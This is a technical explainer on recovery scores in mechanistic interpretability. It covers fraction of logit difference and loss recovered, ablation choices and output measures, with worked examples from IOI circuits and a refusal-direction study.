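# Normalized recovery scores in interpretability: fraction of logit difference and loss recovered

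## What a recovery score measures

A recovery score is the percentage of a neural network's behaviour that one part of the network can account for. Researchers use it in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal components of a trained network produce its outputs, and by what steps. For example, they might report that a circuit "recovers 87% of the model's performance". To calculate the score, a researcher measures the network's output with everything intact, then with the information that matters for the task disrupted, and then with the disruption removed only from the part under study. The score is the percentage of the gap between the disrupted and intact results that is closed by restoring that part.

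### Tokens, logits and prediction loss

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of the results for the whole vocabulary. Every token shares that divisor, so the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

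Prediction loss measures how well the model predicts real text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many positions. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), one hundredth gives 4.61, and certainty in the right token gives zero, so a lower loss is better.

The models in question are transformers, which keep a running total at each token position, a vector called the residual stream. Attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLPs, small networks that process one position at a time, read from this stream and add their outputs to it, layer after layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) did much to establish this description. The stream is usually described as a shared communication channel,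 for example in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

After the last layer, the model computes the logits by multiplying the stream by a matrix with one column per token. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes the final stream as the sum of the model's starting vector and everything the heads and MLPs wrote. Apart from a rescaling step, each logit is therefore also a sum. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked this in models of three to four billion parameters and found that the contributions of all heads and MLPs added up to the model's own answer logit to within 0.05 nats. No single head directly supplied more than 0.2 nats, so an answer of 1.3 nats had to come from at least seven heads. Because an answer is a sum, it makes sense to ask what share of it a given subset of components supplies.

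### The running example

Researchers still use GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, as the standard test bed for this work, although it is tiny by current standards. It completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made it the best-studied case in the field. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items, and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases, but its mean probability was only 49% because the model also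 assigns probability to continuations that are neither name.

To find which components determine the name the model predicts, a researcher needs a second prompt for comparison. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence above as the clean prompt and "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" as the corrupted prompt, whose right answer is "John". The logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's on both prompts, so it is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. Because the prompts differ in only one name, components that detect English, or detect that a name should come next, behave the same on both. Subtracting the logits also filters out the effect of any component that raises both names equally.

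Other tasks follow the same pattern. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) pairs "The book on the table" with "The books on the table" and defines the logit difference as the summed logits of singular verbs minus the summed logits of plural verbs.

### Keeping a circuit and disrupting the rest

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers believe performs a particular task. Its complement is the rest of the model. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Each head is included only at certain token positions, so the circuit covers 1.1% of the possible head-position pairs.

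To test such a proposal, researchers ablate the complement. They overwrite its activations (the internal values it computes) with values that carry no information about the answer, then check whether the model still does the task. Setting activations to zero is simplest, but Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an activation's usual average. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated, so that no name is the obvious answer. Such averages remove whatever varies from prompt to prompt, such as which name a head passes on, and keep whatever is constant, such as the fact that it passes on a name.

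Resample ablation replaces an activation with one from another prompt, usually the corrupted one. Many papers call this activation patching, and it works in two directions. A researcher can run the model on the clean prompt, write corrupted activations into everything outside the part under study (the complement), and check whether the behaviour holds. Or the researcher can run the model on the corrupted prompt, write clean activations into the part under study, and check whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these noising and denoising and warn that they are not symmetric. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe one difference. When the input is corrupted and only the circuit's activations are clean, the clean signal can still reach the output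 through connections outside the circuit. Ablating the complement on a clean input blocks those routes, provided the ablation is applied to connections rather than whole components.

### The formula

Each of these experiments produces a value of some output measure m, and the recovery score R places that value between two reference values:

R = (m_test − m_low) / (m_high − m_low)

Here m_test comes from the run under test. The upper reference, m_high, counts as 100%, and the lower reference, m_low, counts as 0%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) normalizes the logit difference this way, with the clean run as the upper reference and the corrupted run as the lower.

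Suppose that Mary's logit minus John's is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted prompt. A researcher reruns the corrupted prompt, patches in some heads' activations from the clean run, and gets a difference of 2. The patch has raised the difference by 6 out of a possible 8, so R is 6/8, or 75%. The score also depends on the reference points. If 0% were set at a logit difference of zero instead of −4, the same run would score 50%.

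Adding a constant to all three values does not change R, because the constant cancels in both subtractions. For example, Nanda found that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises John's logit by about 1 relative to Mary's, because John is the more common name. With that bias added, the values in the example become −5 for the corrupted run, 3 for the clean run and 1 for the patched run, and the score is still 6/8.

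Multiplying all three values by a constant doesn't change R either, even when the constant is negative, so the formula also works for measures where lower is better. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 3.0 nats when intact and 5.0 nats with all the relevant components ablated, and restoring a circuit brings it to 3.5 nats. Then R = (3.5 − 5.0) / (3.0 − 5.0) = −1.5 / −2.0, which is again 75%. The intact model's loss is the "upper" reference because it receives the higher score, 100%, even though it is the smaller number.

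Wang and colleagues' 87% fits the same formula with the lower reference set to zero, where the model gives both names equal logits. Their circuit's average logit difference was 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, and 3.10/3.56 is 87%.

### Why researchers normalize, and what the percentage drops

Raw values are hard to compare. A logit difference of 2 would be more than half of what GPT-2 small achieves on IOI, but might be a small part of what another model achieves on another task. Losses are also hard to compare because they depend on how predictable the text is as well as on the model. Some measures also have different units. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses the logit difference for IOI but a difference in probabilities, which can never exceed 1, for greater-than, a task where the model must complete a span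 of years with a later year. Dividing each by its own gap puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, so for either task one can count the connections a circuit needs to reach 85%.

However, R does not show how large the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is. If every number in the worked example were a hundred times smaller, with −0.04 for the corrupted run, 0.04 for the clean run and 0.02 for the patched run, R would still be 75%. Yet a logit difference of 4 makes Mary about 55 times as probable as John, while a difference of 0.04 makes her only 4% more probable, a preference so small that it hardly needs explaining.

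A recovery score also doesn't account for the size of the circuit. A "circuit" that contains the whole model scores 100% automatically, so Heimersheim and Nanda find it more impressive to recover 80% of performance with 1% of the components than 90% with 10%.

### One formula under several names

Papers use different names for this formula, and the same name can refer to different formulas. Miller and colleagues call the IOI version, with its lower reference at zero, "logit difference recovered". *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses "normalized logit-difference recovery" and takes the ablated model as the lower reference. It reports a median of 0.95 and a range from 0.53 to 1.25, which is possible because the formula doesn't cap R at 1. When m is prediction loss, the score is usually called "loss recovered", which is common in work on sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a model's activations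 from a small number of active features.

The recovery score is most often called "faithfulness", meaning how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's when the rest of the model is ablated. Wang and colleagues originally used the word for the plain difference between the two, which was 0.46 for their circuit and is better when smaller. Some later authors write "normalized faithfulness" to make clear that they mean the ratio. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) defines faithfulness as the fraction of a performance gap that a circuit recovers, with performance measured as the correct answer's logit divided by the largest logit. The upper reference is the unmodified Llama-3 model, and the lower reference is the same model with every attention head and MLP neuron replaced by its average.

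Papers also differ in which way the scale runs. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a "recovery score" that is 1 when no attention heads have their clean activations restored and 0 when all of them do, so lower is better. This score equals 1 − R when the upper reference for R is the run that restores every head. If the clean value of 4 in the worked example came from such a run, the patched run would score 25% on this scale.

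### A recent use, with the raw numbers

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, applied the formula to refusal, a chat model's tendency to turn down harmful requests. Earlier work had found a single direction in a model's activations whose removal makes the model stop refusing. The two researchers wanted to know how much of the refusal signal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters, passes through that direction. They measured refusal log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the model refuses, at the end of each of 64 harmful prompts.

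The intact model's log-odds averaged 4.943. Ablating the 3,000 connections that scored highest for building up the refusal direction at layer 15 lowered the average to −9.734, while ablating matched random sets of connections left it between 4.55 and 4.70. With the 3,000 connections still ablated, the researchers then restored one number per prompt token, the activation's component along the refusal direction at layer 15. This raised the log-odds to 4.099. The score is (4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734), or 13.833/14.677, which gives the reported 94.2% (95% confidence interval 90.7% to 97.6%). Restoring the entire layer-15 state returned the log-odds to 4.943, a score of 100%.

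That is strong evidence that, for this particular ablation, most of the lost signal runs through one direction. In the raw values that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report, the missing 5.8% is a shortfall of 0.844 in log-odds, so the typical odds of refusal are lower than the intact model's by a factor of about 2.3. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues scores only 87%, but its shortfall is 0.46 in log-odds, which lowers the odds by a factor of about 1.6. The refusal experiment gets the higher percentage despite its larger raw error because its reference values are almost 15 units apart, while those of the IOI circuit are only 3.56 apart.

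## Choosing the two reference points

The upper reference is nearly always the intact model's output on clean prompts. The lower reference is harder to choose. It should be the output of a model that lacks the information under study, but there are several ways to remove that information, and each removes something slightly different.

### A fixed zero or a measured value

Suppose the logit difference on a clean prompt is 4 and falls to 3 when a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the intact model's, which here gives 3/4, or 75%. This is a one-reference score, because only the 100% point is measured, from the intact model, while 0% is fixed at a logit difference of zero.

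A two-reference score takes the lower value from a run in which the researcher ablates the whole model. If that run gives −4, the score is (3 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 87.5%. If it gives +2, the score is (3 − 2)/(4 − 2), or 50%. The formula can also be written as

R = 1 − (m_high − m_test) / (m_high − m_low)

which makes the reason plain. The circuit falls short of the model by 1 in all three cases, and that 1 is a quarter of a gap of 4, an eighth of a gap of 8 and half of a gap of 2.

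One would expect a lower reference of −4 after replacing the model's activations with those from a prompt whose right answer is the other name. The lower reference could be +2 if the right answers happened to be common words, which get higher logits even without information from the prompt. For IOI, zero is a sensible guess after mean ablation over sentences with three unrelated names, because the model should then give both candidates similar logits.

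However, adding a constant to every logit difference changes the one-reference score, while the constant cancels out of the two-reference score. If a fixed bias lowers every logit difference in the example by 1, the one-reference score drops from 3/4 to 2/3.

Recent papers mostly measure the lower reference, but in different ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces every node in the model with its average activation. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) instead uses activations from a randomly chosen prompt with a different answer. Both papers call the resulting score "faithfulness", so readers can't tell from the name which baseline counts as 0%.

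A measured lower reference can also fall above the upper reference or very close to it. *Query Circuits* (2025) scored circuits on single multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. On one question, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 0.17 on the clean prompt and 0.39 on the corrupted one, so the "lower" reference was above the upper. The circuit scored 0.09, worse than the model, but its normalized score was 1.32. On another question, the upper and lower references were −0.04 and −0.16, a gap of only 0.12, so a circuit value of 0.10 produced a normalized score of 2.15. The paper instead scores the circuit by its distance from the intact model, which gives 0.68 and 0.00 for the same two circuits.

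### What each kind of ablation removes

Most studies choose among four replacements for an activation.

| Ablation | Removes | Leaves in place | What 0% stands for when the whole model is ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component wrote, including its usual average | Nothing | A model whose components write nothing |
| Mean | Whatever varies across the averaging set | Whatever is constant across it | A model with only the features common to those prompts |
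| Noise | Some or most of the information in the noised tokens | The other tokens, and whatever survives the noise | A model reading a garbled prompt |
| Resample | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever they share | The model's response to the other prompt |

Zero ablation is the hardest test because it removes even the background signal that later components normally receive. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a circuit had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Zero is also an arbitrary value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, and reruns its main zero-ablation experiments with averages as a check. Zero ablation is still a common lower reference in loss-recovered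 scores for sparse autoencoders, where the damage it does widens the gap between the two reference points.

The effect of mean ablation depends heavily on which prompts go into the average. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, and the model needs that signal for the task. An average over IOI sentences would have kept the signal, so Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names instead. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that each position always had the same grammatical role.

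Resample ablation replaces the right information with specific wrong information. Miller and colleagues show this with a task in which Pythia-2.8B names a famous athlete's sport from three options. When they replaced all activations with averages, the model picked the right sport about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%. If the intact model gets every prompt right and a circuit gets 60% right, the circuit scores about 40% with a lower reference of 33% and 60% with a lower reference of 0%.

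The circuit's own value also changes with the ablation, which can partly offset the change in the lower reference. Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 4. A circuit reaches 3 under mean ablation, where the lower reference is 0, but only 2 under resample ablation, where the lower reference is −4. The two-reference score is 75% both times, while the plain ratio to the model falls from 75% to 50%. This offset isn't guaranteed, and it did not occur in the sports task, where the published circuit also got 0% under resample ablation, the same as the fully ablated model. Miller and colleagues don't count this result against the circuit, because it came from a project to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find everything the task needs.

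*The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation and resampling compute different things. Mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling over many prompts averages the effects of different activations. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, and a later component squares that output. Mean ablation inserts 0, so the later component outputs 0, which it never does when the model runs normally. With resampling, the later component always outputs 1.

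Noise is the least controlled of the four. The usual method adds random numbers to the embeddings (the input vectors) of the important tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. This doesn't require a second prompt. But Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if the noise is only slightly weaker, the model can still recover the right answer, in which case the lower reference isn't low.

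### The corrupted prompt decides what the score is about

In resample ablation, the researcher chooses what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which components handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version shows which handle language. A pair of prompts that differ only in asking for the city or the country shows which components select the fact to recall. A circuit could score 90% in one of these experiments and close to 0% in another.

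Similarly, in IOI, if the corrupted sentence swaps which of the two names is repeated, components that detect any repetition can behave the same way on both sentences, because both contain a repeat. If it uses three different names, the score also depends on those components. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when exploring what individual components do, and changes to everything the hypothesis covers when confirming a finished circuit.

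*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four ways of corrupting the sequence in a task where protein models have to detect repeated stretches. These include masking amino acids and swapping them according to BLOSUM, a standard table of amino-acid substitutions. The choice of corruption affected how many components a circuit needed for 85% faithfulness more than it affected the underlying mechanism.

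That paper also uses an unusual upper reference. When the researchers tested each circuit under corruptions other than the one used to find it, they set 100% at the score of the circuit found with the test corruption, rather than at the intact model's score. That circuit itself scored about 85%, so "100%" on this scale means roughly 85% of the intact model's performance.

### Noising and denoising

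The direction of patching matters as much as the source of the activations. Noising, which patches corrupted activations into a clean run, shows which activations the behaviour needs. Denoising, which patches clean activations into a corrupted run, shows which activations are enough to restore it.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why noising and denoising can disagree. Suppose component C produces the answer only if A and B both supply the right input. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so noising shows that A matters. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, so denoising makes A look irrelevant. If C needs only one of the two inputs, restoring A is enough to recover the behaviour, but corrupting A does no harm while B is intact, so only denoising shows that A matters.

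Both arrangements occur in real models. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like the first, and redundant heads, such as some in the IOI circuit, behave like the second. Wang and colleagues ablated all of the circuit's Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, took over. That ablation alone would make the Name Movers seem nearly useless.

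*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find such backups in GPT-2 small by ranking heads. Ranking them by the effect of ablating each head alone scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with noise and 0.753 with averages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own ranking, which conditions on other heads being ablated, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacements. The choice of replacement therefore mattered less once the method accounted for redundancy.

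Denoising can also miss the earlier steps of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, but denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already includes the result of the earlier steps, so restoring it raises the logit of "Prize" even though those steps are still corrupted.

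A high denoising score therefore shows that the information needed for the output passes through the restored activations. It doesn't show that they include the components that computed this information earlier. In an extreme case from Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's refusal experiment, restoring the entire layer-15 state necessarily gave exactly 100%, because the ablated connections could affect the output only through that state.

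To get evidence that a circuit is complete, a researcher has to corrupt everything outside it. In the "Nobel Peace" example, denoising can succeed by restoring two connections (from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron), but noising succeeds only if the researcher leaves three connections clean, including the one from the head to the neuron. A high score then shows that the circuit can do the task by itself, but it doesn't rule out a second route outside the circuit that can also do it. To check for one, a researcher can ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model intact, and see whether performance collapses.

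### How far the IOI score moves

Zhang and Nanda made an early systematic study of how such decisions affect patching results, comparing ways of corrupting the prompt and ways of measuring the output. Miller and colleagues then examined a larger set of decisions and tested how they change the scores of published circuits. They describe an ablation by six choices:

- the size of the units, such as whole heads or single neurons
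- whether to ablate nodes (a component's entire output), edges (the connection from one component to another) or complete paths from input to output
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- the direction, which is to destroy the clean signal or to restore it
- the set of components, which is the circuit or its complement

When they compared seven earlier studies, every one of them differed from all the others in at least one of these choices.

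They then returned to the IOI circuit. Its published score of 87% came from ablating nodes at the token positions outside the circuit, using averages over about seven sentences per template. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, and with specific token positions the median went well above 100%, meaning the circuit overshot the full model. This result troubled them most because that test best matched how Wang and colleagues had described their circuit, as a set of edges at particular positions.

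Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, a difference that was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. Ablating at all token positions also lowered the score. And the score rose steadily with the number of sentences in the average. (They found, too, that it depends on the order of averaging and varies widely from prompt to prompt.)

The size of the averaging set probably affects the score because an average over n sentences still contains a trace of the particular names in them, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With seven sentences, the trace is about 38% of the variation in a single sentence, and with a hundred it is 10%. An average over only a few sentences therefore still pushes the model slightly towards particular wrong names. Resample ablation is the case where n is 1, which would help explain why it scored lower than mean ablation.

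The pattern was similar for a circuit that completes Python docstrings in a small attention-only model. The original study ablated nodes with resampled activations. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much better with mean activations than with resampled ones, so the published circuit might have looked stronger or weaker with a different ablation method. Restricting the circuit to the token positions in its own description lowered its scores, which suggests that it relied on computation at other positions.

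The 87% figure can still be correct, but it measures the 26 heads together with one way of ablating everything else, so it has no definite meaning unless the ablation method is specified.

### A model where the right circuit depends on the ablation

A trained model might still have a single correct circuit that some ablations measure badly. Miller and colleagues tested this idea on models whose mechanism is known in advance. They used Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer.

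In their main example, X-Proportion, the model outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. Only two components of the two-layer model do anything. The first-layer MLP marks each "x", and the second-layer attention head averages the marks up to the current position.

To do so, the head needs each token's position, which it gets from an edge that runs directly from the input. The edge also carries information about the characters, but the head uses only the positions.

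Suppose the researcher ablates that edge by resampling from the corrupted prompt z, w, w, y, x. The characters change but their positions don't, so the head receives the same positional information as before and the output doesn't change. By this test, the edge isn't part of the circuit. If the researcher instead replaces the edge's activation with zeros, the positional information disappears and the model fails, so by that test the edge is essential.

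Mean ablation preserves positional information if the average is taken separately at each position, but destroys it if the average is pooled over all positions. The term "mean ablation" is therefore an incomplete description without saying which average was used.

Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this model to test three automatic methods for finding circuits. They compared the results with the edges that the model needs under zero ablation, although the methods themselves used resample ablation or approximations to it. None of the three matched perfectly. Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under resample ablation as the reference, and adapted two of the methods to score edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, so the apparent failure had come from using different ablations for the methods and the reference.

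Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. The researcher has to decide this, because the model doesn't determine it.

### Tests on larger models and newer circuits

Later work confirms that the choices matter, but the direction of their effect varies. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, producing D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers varied how common the tokens were and examined the edges that the circuits shared across all conditions.

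Accuracy was between 12% and 62% when they kept only those shared edges, and between 51% and 99% when they kept every outgoing connection of the components those edges came from. The difference grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. The stricter edge test lowered the score here, although it had raised it for IOI. This may be partly because accuracy can't exceed 100%, while a circuit's logit difference can exceed the model's. In both cases, though, the node test and the edge test were tests of different circuits.

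The replacement value mattered just as much. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the shared edges and added those that appeared in only one condition's circuits. This raised accuracy by 76 percentage points under resample ablation, 14 under mean ablation and 0.4 under zero ablation.

They also used the comparison to explain away an inconvenient result. Under resample ablation, the added edges helped slightly more on the kind of tokens they came from than on other kinds, which could be a sign of specialized mechanisms. They attribute this advantage to the resampling because it vanished under zero ablation and wasn't statistically significant under mean ablation. Two results weaken this explanation. Under zero ablation, the larger models were close to chance, so there was little room for any advantage to appear. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the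 one-billion-parameter model was larger than under resample ablation, at about 7 points compared with 3.

Mean ablation isn't reliably gentler either. *Circuit Condensation* used corrupted-prompt activations, then also tested its docstring circuits under mean ablation. Scores for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity grows with the share of edges ablated. If so, scores depend most on the ablation method for small circuits, which are the ones researchers most want to find. The method can also affect which of two circuits looks better, although *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found misleading rankings under resample, mean and zero ablation.

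### Are some ablations simply worse?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. Researchers should use zeros if they want the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and averages over similar sentences if they take that for granted and want to know how the model picks between two names. On this view, the two scores measure different things, so neither is a correction of the other.

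By contrast, Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that ablating a component can harm performance in two ways. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the prompt. What they call spoofing inserts misleading information, either by making the model treat the prompt as a different one or by creating a combination of signals that did not occur in training. Only the harm from deletion reflects what the component contributes. The 0% accuracy in the sports task shows spoofing, since guessing would give 33%.

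Their solution is optimal ablation. It replaces the activation with a constant a*, chosen so that the ablated model's predictions stay as close as possible to the intact model's:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction on prompt x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures the distance between them. Fixing the component at a constant removes all its information about x. No replacement independent of x gives a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and the mean are themselves constants. Resampling from randomly drawn prompts averages the losses of many constants, and that average can't be lower than the smallest of them.

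By this standard, most of the damage in ordinary ablation experiments comes from spoofing. Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs one at a time on IOI. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling from random IOI prompts, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. It did 88.9% as much damage as using activations from a matched prompt with different names, which supports the common advice to use carefully paired prompts where they exist.

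In Li and Janson's factual-recall experiment, changing the lower reference from noise to optimal ablation widened the gap in recovery scores between important and unimportant layers. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6% on prompts about well-known subjects. Adding noise to the subject lowered this to 12.3%, and optimal ablation lowered it to 8.7%. Li and Janson then restored clean attention outputs at the last token, five layers at a time. With optimal ablation, the best group of layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group recovered more than 20.2%. Groups in the middle of the model recovered less with optimal ablation, averaging 1.7% compared with 7.0% with noise.

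Zhang and Nanda had already found signs that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. One early head in GPT-2 small helps with IOI by signalling that a name is repeated. Under noise, the head appeared harmful on two of their three output measures, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. This didn't happen when they swapped names instead. They don't claim that noise-based results are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks the equivalent of name-swapping gave clearer results.

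One problem with optimal ablation is that the researcher tunes the constants to make the ablated model succeed, so a good score reflects the tuned constants as well as the circuit. Part of Li and Janson's evidence that this is harmless comes from comparing automatically found circuits with hand-made ones for IOI and greater-than. Under other ablations, automatic searches found smaller circuits with 70% to 85% less error than the hand-made ones, but under optimal ablation the best circuits of the same size had only 29% to 42% less. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation because careful human analysis had presumably found the important components. Their argument assumes that the hand-made circuits are roughly correct, which is what a recovery score is supposed to test. The method has still gained some use, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes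 it as an option for finding circuits.

The two views can be reconciled. X-Proportion concerns only deletion. Zeros remove the positions and resampling doesn't, and a researcher might reasonably want either. Spoofing is different because researchers don't aim to measure how badly a model copes with contradictory signals. Once they have decided what information to remove, it makes sense to prefer the replacement that does the least additional harm.

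There is less agreement about which replacement to use. *Causal scrubbing*, a method from Redwood Research for testing explanations of a model, uses resampled activations, on the grounds that zeros and averages take the model outside its normal range "in an unprincipled manner". The model does produce the resampled activations, although they may be inconsistent with the activations around them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends averages, arguing that although they can push activations outside the plausible range, this should hurt performance much more often than it helps. If that is right, a circuit's score under mean ablation tends to be too low.

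Others have built cases where the error goes the other way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions produce activations unlike any the model produces on its own. This is often harmless, because later components ignore the difference. But in the paper's synthetic examples, the unusual activations switched on a normally inactive pathway, which produced the behaviour the researcher was hoping to see, so the intervention would score as a success. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses how to tell the harmless cases from the harmful ones, and notes that in a real network there is no ground truth about which interventions succeed for the right reason.

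## Choosing the output measure: logit difference, probability or KL divergence

To compute a recovery score, a researcher reduces the output of each run (clean, corrupted and patched) to a single number, m. The logit difference, the probability of the right answer and the KL divergence all come from the same logits, but they usually give different recovery scores. A patch can score 25% by logit difference, 10% by probability and 48% by KL divergence.

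### The softmax bends the scale

As before, replacing every value of m with am + b, where a isn't zero, leaves R unchanged. A nonlinear transformation such as the softmax can change R, because it stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others.

The simplest case is a model with only two possible answers, Mary with logit x and John with logit y. The softmax gives Mary the probability

p = eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − y)) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ)

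where Δ is the logit difference, x − y. The graph of p against Δ is an S-shaped curve with slope p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at Δ = 0 and about 0.018 at Δ = 4, so a small increase in Δ adds 14 times as much probability when the model is undecided as when it already favours Mary by 4.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider logits the more natural unit because a transformer's components add their outputs together. A head that always lowers the logit of the repeated name, John, by 1 adds 1 to Mary's lead whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting logit difference. For example, adding 2 to the logit difference raises p by 38 percentage points from Δ = 0, but by only 1.6 points from Δ = 4. The argument is approximate, since the model rescales the residual stream before computing logits, and some components' outputs depend on those of earlier components.

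### One patch scored four ways

Suppose that Δ is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, so p is 98.2% and 1.8%. The logit difference, p and the logarithm of p can all go straight into the formula for R. KL divergence needs one more step because it compares two distributions. For a clean distribution P and another distribution Q, it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(i) · ln(P(i) / Q(i))

with the sum taken over all possible answers i. The clean run's divergence from itself is zero, so the upper reference is 0 and the lower reference is the corrupted run's divergence from the clean run. The formula for R then becomes

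R = 1 − KL(clean, patched) / KL(clean, corrupted)

Here KL(clean, corrupted) is 3.856 nats. If the patched run has Δ = 2, its divergence from the clean run is 0.073 nats, and the score is 1 − 0.073/3.856, or 98.1%. The table gives all four scores for each of four possible patch results.

| Patched Δ | p in the patched run | R, logit difference | R, probability | R, log probability | R, KL divergence |
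|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 25% | 10.5% | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50% | 50.0% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 75% | 89.5% | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 125% | 101.6% | 100.4% | 99.5% |

With the logit difference, every 2-unit increase adds 25 percentage points to the recovery score. With probability, the first 2 units above the corrupted run add 10.5 points and the next 2 add 39.5, because the S-curve is steepest in the middle. The curve is nearly flat beyond the clean run, so an overshoot that scores 125% on the logit difference scores less than 102% on probability.

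A recovery score based on log probability rises fastest early in the recovery. When p is small, ln p is almost equal to Δ, so it rises one for one with Δ. As p approaches 1, ln p levels off near zero. A patched model that assigns equal probability to the two names (Δ = 0) therefore already scores 83%.

The KL scores are close to the log-probability scores because each token's term in the KL sum is weighted by its clean probability, which is 98.2% for Mary. The two scores differ in the last row, at Δ = 6, where Mary is more likely than in the clean run and John's probability has fallen from 1.8% to 0.2%. KL divergence is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, so this difference keeps the KL score below 100%. The score can never exceed 100%, but it is negative if the patched output is further from the clean output than the corrupted output is.

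When the clean model is confident, overshooting lowers the KL score only slightly. In this example, falling short by 2 lowers the score by 1.9 points, while overshooting by 2 lowers it by 0.5. A patched run with Δ = 12, three times the clean value, would still score 96.7%, about the same as one with Δ = 1.6, so a researcher couldn't distinguish the two runs by KL score alone.

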